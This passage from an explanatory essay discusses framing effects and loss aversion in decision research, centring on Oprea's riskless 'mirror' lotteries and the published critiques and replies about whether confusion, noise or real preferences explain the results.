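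A patient can make the same kind of inference. Suppose doctors describe a new operation by its survival rate 80% of the time when it works better than the usual treatment, but only 40% of the time when it works worse. Otherwise they give the death rate. A patient who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the operation is better should raise that to 67% on hearing that 90 in 100 survive (0.8 ÷ 1.2), and lower it to 25% on hearing that 10 in 100 die (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Both statements give the same death rate, but it is reasonable for the patient to respond to them differently because the doctor's choice of wording is evidence about how the treatments compare. If the patient already knows how well the usual treatment works, the wording gives no further information.

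Information leakage is a good explanation for much attribute framing. Few shoppers know how much fat mince usually contains, so "75% lean" may tell them that this mince is leaner than most. Leakage would also explain why the labels made less difference when Levin and Gaeth let consumers taste the meat, though their averaging model explains that too.

The disease problem is harder to explain this way. A reader who knows that exactly 200 of 600 people will live gains nothing from a hint about what usually happens. The reader could still infer a recommendation from the wording, since someone who favors the sure program might prefer to talk about the people it saves. The keep/lose task leaves little room for either kind of hint, because players already know the starting sum and see both wordings. Yet all 20 of De Martino's players gambled more often after the "lose" wording. Perhaps they were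 applying a habit that is reasonable in conversation but a mistake in this task.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects the premise that rational preferences stay the same however the options are described. His example, which Kühberger recounts, comes from Greek tragedy. Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or leave his fleet unable to sail for Troy. The sacrifice can be described as obeying Artemis or as murdering his child.

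Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon can rationally prefer obeying Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, while knowing that the obedience and the murder are the same act. Each description brings out a reason that the other obscures, so he would understand his situation less well if he used only one.

One objection is that these preferences can't guide Agamemnon. He has to kill Iphigenia or spare her, and either choice goes against one of his preferences. They would also let a trader exploit him. Suppose he is about to fail his fleet and pays a little to switch to obeying Artemis. The trader then reminds him that this is murder, and he pays again to switch back. He has then paid twice to end up where he started. He could refuse to trade because he knows that both descriptions fit the same act, but then he needs some way of ranking the act that doesn't depend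 on its description.

A simpler interpretation of the example is that the sacrifice is one act with two important features, which Agamemnon finds hard to weigh. The descriptions then work like emphasis frames. Kühberger doubts that the argument extends to equivalence frames. A project with a 70% chance of success has a 30% chance of failure, so neither description gives a reason that the other leaves out. Someone who approves the project under one wording and rejects it under the other would find that hard to defend.

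### What would justify the word "bias"

An experiment can rule out the more charitable explanations one at a time. For example, participants could watch a coin toss decide which wording they will read. The wording then carries no information about the experimenter's opinion, so if information leakage causes the framing effect, the effect should disappear, or at least shrink if people are slow to drop a habit. The descriptions should also be complete and say "exactly".

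Researchers should ask participants, after they choose, how many people live and how many die under each outcome. Someone who gets these numbers wrong may have stable preferences but have done the arithmetic wrong. Choosing differently under the two wordings is then still a mistake, but a mistake about the facts, which a clearer description might correct.

Other participants may know all the numbers and be nearly indifferent between the options, so by their own standards they lose almost nothing by following the wording. An experimenter can check this by offering a small sum for taking the other option. If a few cents change their choice, the wording didn't overturn a strong preference.

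Finally, participants should see both wordings side by side and say whether they want to change either answer. Some will agree that the problems are the same and change one answer, which is good evidence that they had made a mistake, though a few may only want to look consistent. Others may keep both answers while agreeing that the outcomes are identical. No further fact about the disease could prove them wrong, and whether they are irrational depends on whether Bermúdez is right.

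### When losses deserve more weight

Loss aversion doesn't violate description invariance by itself. Someone who always measures gains and losses from the same reference point, and gives every loss twice the weight of an equal gain, can be consistent.

Giving losses more weight can be sensible. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe risk-sensitivity theory, which comes from the study of animal behavior and ties the value of a gain or loss to the chance of survival. Similarly, a tenant who has €600 and owes €550 in rent would miss the payment after losing €100, while winning €100 would only leave more to spend. If the same tenant had €500, there would be good reason to give the gain more weight, because winning €100 would cover the rent and losing €100 would change much less, since the tenant couldn't pay anyway.

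Ordinary expected utility also gives losses more weight than equal gains, by an amount that depends on wealth. Lejarraga and Hertwig use a square-root utility curve as an example. For someone with €1,000, losing €100 takes away 1.05 times as much utility as winning €100 adds. For someone with €100, the ratio is 2.4.

These reasons don't apply to most people who refuse a $10 bet in an experiment. Their refusals might express a real dislike of losing, or they might be mistakes people make because gambles are hard to evaluate.

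### Lotteries with the risk taken out

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to tell these possibilities apart by removing the risk. He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 that held $25 and 10 that were empty. The lottery paid the contents of one randomly chosen box, while its "mirror" paid the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. A lottery and its mirror look the same and require similar calculations, but only the lottery is risky. Anyone who values this mirror at $18 is therefore making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

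Two of the 12 tasks measured loss aversion. In one, participants chose between $0 and an even chance of losing $10 or winning a larger sum, which rose by $2 from row to row. Someone who refuses when the gain is $16 and accepts when it is $18 gets a λ of 1.7, which is the midpoint of $17 divided by the $10 loss. In the mirror, half the boxes hold the gain and half hold the loss, so when the gain is $16 the payment is ($16 − $10) ÷ 2 = $3 for certain. Someone who refuses it gives up $3 and can't be avoiding a loss, because no loss is possible.

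The experiment had several versions, with 673 participants in total. In the main version, 184 online participants valued all 12 lotteries and all 12 mirrors. In the lotteries, λ was between 1.5 and nearly 2. The mirrors produced a similar pattern, about 80% as strong.

The other tasks involved only gains or only losses. People were risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses. Prospect theory explains this fourfold pattern mainly by probability weighting. The pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors, which involve no probabilities, as in the lotteries.

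People who deviated more from expected value in the mirrors also deviated more in the lotteries. The correlation was 0.62 for deviations in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Only 14% of participants showed the predicted pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much apparent loss aversion and probability weighting comes from complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth.

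Difficult arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. In another version, students played for stakes five times as high. Their loss aversion in mirrors was 54% as strong as in lotteries, so a real dislike of losses may explain more of the loss aversion among careful participants.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that the mirrors had confused people. Simonsohn summarized their critique on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before each set of tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how the tasks paid, retrying each question until they got it right. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median valuations of mirrors equaled their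 expected values, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

The participants also contradicted themselves unusually often. For example, 21% valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even people with perfect scores on the questions made such errors 12.4% of the time.

Oprea answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, not to test them. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as people received corrections. People who made more errors in training also deviated more from expected value in both mirrors and lotteries. If they had simply mistaken mirrors for lotteries, their lottery valuations should not have been affected. Oprea thinks the errors mostly reflect low effort.

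This is a good reason not to treat everyone who missed a question as permanently confused, but it is a weaker answer to the high rate of contradictory valuations, which participants gave after the training. Whether the cause was confusion or low effort, Oprea's participants gave noisier answers than people usually do in such experiments, so we can't use their mistakes to estimate how common the same mistakes were in earlier studies.

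### How random answers can look like prospect theory

Noise matters here because random answers to a price list don't cancel out. Suppose a list runs from $0 to $25, and a bored participant switches at a random row. The average answer will be about $12.50, whatever the chance of winning. The same happens with a list of losses:

| Prospect | Expected value | Average random answer | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
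| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $12.50 | Risk seeking |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $12.50 | Risk averse |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$12.50 | Risk averse |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$12.50 | Risk seeking |

These answers show the whole fourfold pattern, although the participant has no attitude to risk. Random answers can also look like loss aversion, as they do on price lists where no loss is larger than the gain.

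In a choice between two options, random answers pull the result toward an even split. Suppose people choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25. If 70% of them always take the gamble, as prospect theory predicts, and 30% press a button at random, the gamble gets 85% of the choices instead of 100%. Random answers therefore shrink the measured effect and can't create one. Similarly, if a fifth of participants in the disease problem choose at random and the others show a 50-point difference between frames, the observed difference is 40 points.

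Choices between two options should therefore be a better way to compare lotteries with mirrors, but two experiments of this kind produced conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices for both, but Wu found large differences. His participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Wu's results didn't fully fit prospect theory, since only about half of the participants took the lottery with a 10% chance of winning. The result Simonsohn highlights concerns only gains, so it is evidence about probability weighting, not loss aversion.

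### The mean and the median

Oprea's other main reply was that Banki and colleagues got their result partly by switching from means to medians. Among people who made no training errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, for both loss aversion and the fourfold pattern.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people correctly value a mirror at $2.50, 30 value it at $10 and 10 value it at $1. The median is $2.50, so the typical person makes no mistake, but the mean is $4.60 because most of the mistaken values are too high.

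Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the median because most of the mirror medians stayed exactly the same when the researchers repeatedly resampled the data. By contrast, few people gave answers close to the mean, only about 3% for the mirror of a 10% chance of $25. Simonsohn came to think that the share of people who show the predicted pattern is more informative than the mean or the median. Most people who made no training errors were risk seeking for unlikely lottery gains, but most were not for the matching mirrors.

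Oprea replied that such measures hide the direction of the mistakes. In his second *Reply to Data Colada*, he noted that errors in the direction prospect theory predicts were three times as common as errors in the other direction, for both mirrors and lotteries. But noise could produce a ratio like this. On a list from $0 to $25, three out of four random answers would be above $6.25, the correct value for a 25% chance of $25. For a 10% chance, nine out of ten would be above the correct value of $2.50.

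Noise could also explain why people who made more mistakes in mirrors deviated more in lotteries, since someone who answers carelessly will tend to do so in both. Oprea accepts much of this. In his first *Reply to Data Colada*, he argued that the mirrors were meant to detect careless and simplified answers. If people use the same shortcuts to value lotteries, researchers are partly measuring those shortcuts when they think they are measuring attitudes to risk.

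That warning is reasonable for any study that uses price lists, but it doesn't show how much of a typical λ comes from error. The two loss aversion tasks were also slightly imprecise. Simonsohn notes that in the task with a $10 loss, participants could not give the break-even answer. With midpoint scoring and gains in $2 steps, someone who understands the mirror perfectly would get a λ of 0.9 or 1.1. An error of 0.1 is too small to explain an average λ well above 1, but it makes the median in that task hard to interpret.

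### What prospect theory was meant to explain

Wakker (2025) argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* that Oprea's results would support prospect theory even if nobody had been confused. Kahneman and Tversky never presented loss aversion or probability weighting as rational, and wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based the value function on general principles of perception. People notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels, and Kahneman and Tversky expected the same to be true of wealth. If loss aversion comes from such general habits, it should also appear in tasks without risk.

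Wakker thinks much of the confusion comes from the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean what would truly be best for a person, while economists usually mean whatever a person chooses. If people refuse a good gamble because they evaluate it badly, the refusal is a preference in the economists' sense but not in Oprea's. Oprea agrees that prospect theory can describe mental shortcuts, and says his evidence supports this long-standing interpretation over the view that the theory describes people's real tastes.

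The distinction matters to anyone who uses λ to give advice. A financial adviser should recommend safer investments if they think a client truly hates losses, but explain the odds again if they think the client has misjudged them. In earlier work that he cites, Wakker treats loss aversion and probability weighting as errors and removes their effects from people's choices to estimate what they really want. This method would give the wrong estimate for a client whose dislike of losses is real.

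### Three ways to look for mistakes

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared methods for telling mistakes from preferences. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals but a perfect ability to calculate would choose differently. Their experiments had more than 4,000 participants. None of the gambles could end in a loss, so the results concern ordinary caution about small gambles, not loss aversion.

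In a typical task, people chose between a 50% chance of $30 and either $14 or $16 for sure. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose the gamble over $14 but take the sure $16, and so would choose the safe option half the time. In the riskless version, a certain payment of "0.5 × $30" replaced the gamble, so choosing $14 instead was plainly a mistake.

The researchers looked for mistakes in three ways. They had people fill in a table with the probabilities and payments for each option, asked how confident they were in each choice, and checked whether the same pattern appeared in the riskless tasks, as Oprea had done. The results pointed in different directions:

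| Method | Share choosing the safe option | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% with correct tables, 67% with incorrect tables | Caution is not a mistake |
| Asking about confidence | 78% when more confident, 43% when less confident | A lack of caution is the mistake |
| Comparing with riskless tasks | 76% with risk, 64% without risk | Caution is a mistake |

Checking understanding was useful but missed some errors. In the riskless tasks, people with correct tables chose the larger payment 97% of the time, compared with 65% for people with incorrect tables. Still, about a quarter of all wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. When one option needed no calculation, these people tended to choose it, perhaps because they distrusted their own arithmetic.

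Low confidence is hard to interpret. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had not been fully confident, the main reason people gave most often was that they couldn't know what they would receive. The researchers concluded that low confidence often doesn't mean that people doubt their choice, because a person can make an excellent decision to gamble and still not know how it will turn out.

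Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, disagreed with this interpretation. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that gave the uncertain payoff as the main reason for low confidence, people said the uncertainty made it hard to know which option was best. Low confidence can therefore show that a decision is difficult. But Enke and Graeber said that researchers had not proposed it as a general test for mistakes, and that confident people are sometimes wrong.

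Bernheim and colleagues checked understanding separately for every task. When they highlighted the absence of risk, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, the excess of safe choices shrank sharply in the riskless tasks (mirrors) but remained strong in the risky ones. This supports Banki and colleagues' suspicion that confusion makes choices in mirrors look more like choices in lotteries.

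A pattern that appears in both kinds of task may not have the same cause in each. Someone who picks $14 over a real gamble is avoiding an actual risk, but someone who picks it over "0.5 × $30" because they doubt their arithmetic is avoiding a risk that they wrongly believe exists. To apply this test to loss aversion, researchers would have to use gambles with real losses and check people's understanding of each one. If people who correctly describe both versions still refuse a favorable gamble but accept its riskless equivalent, misunderstanding the payments can't explain the refusal.
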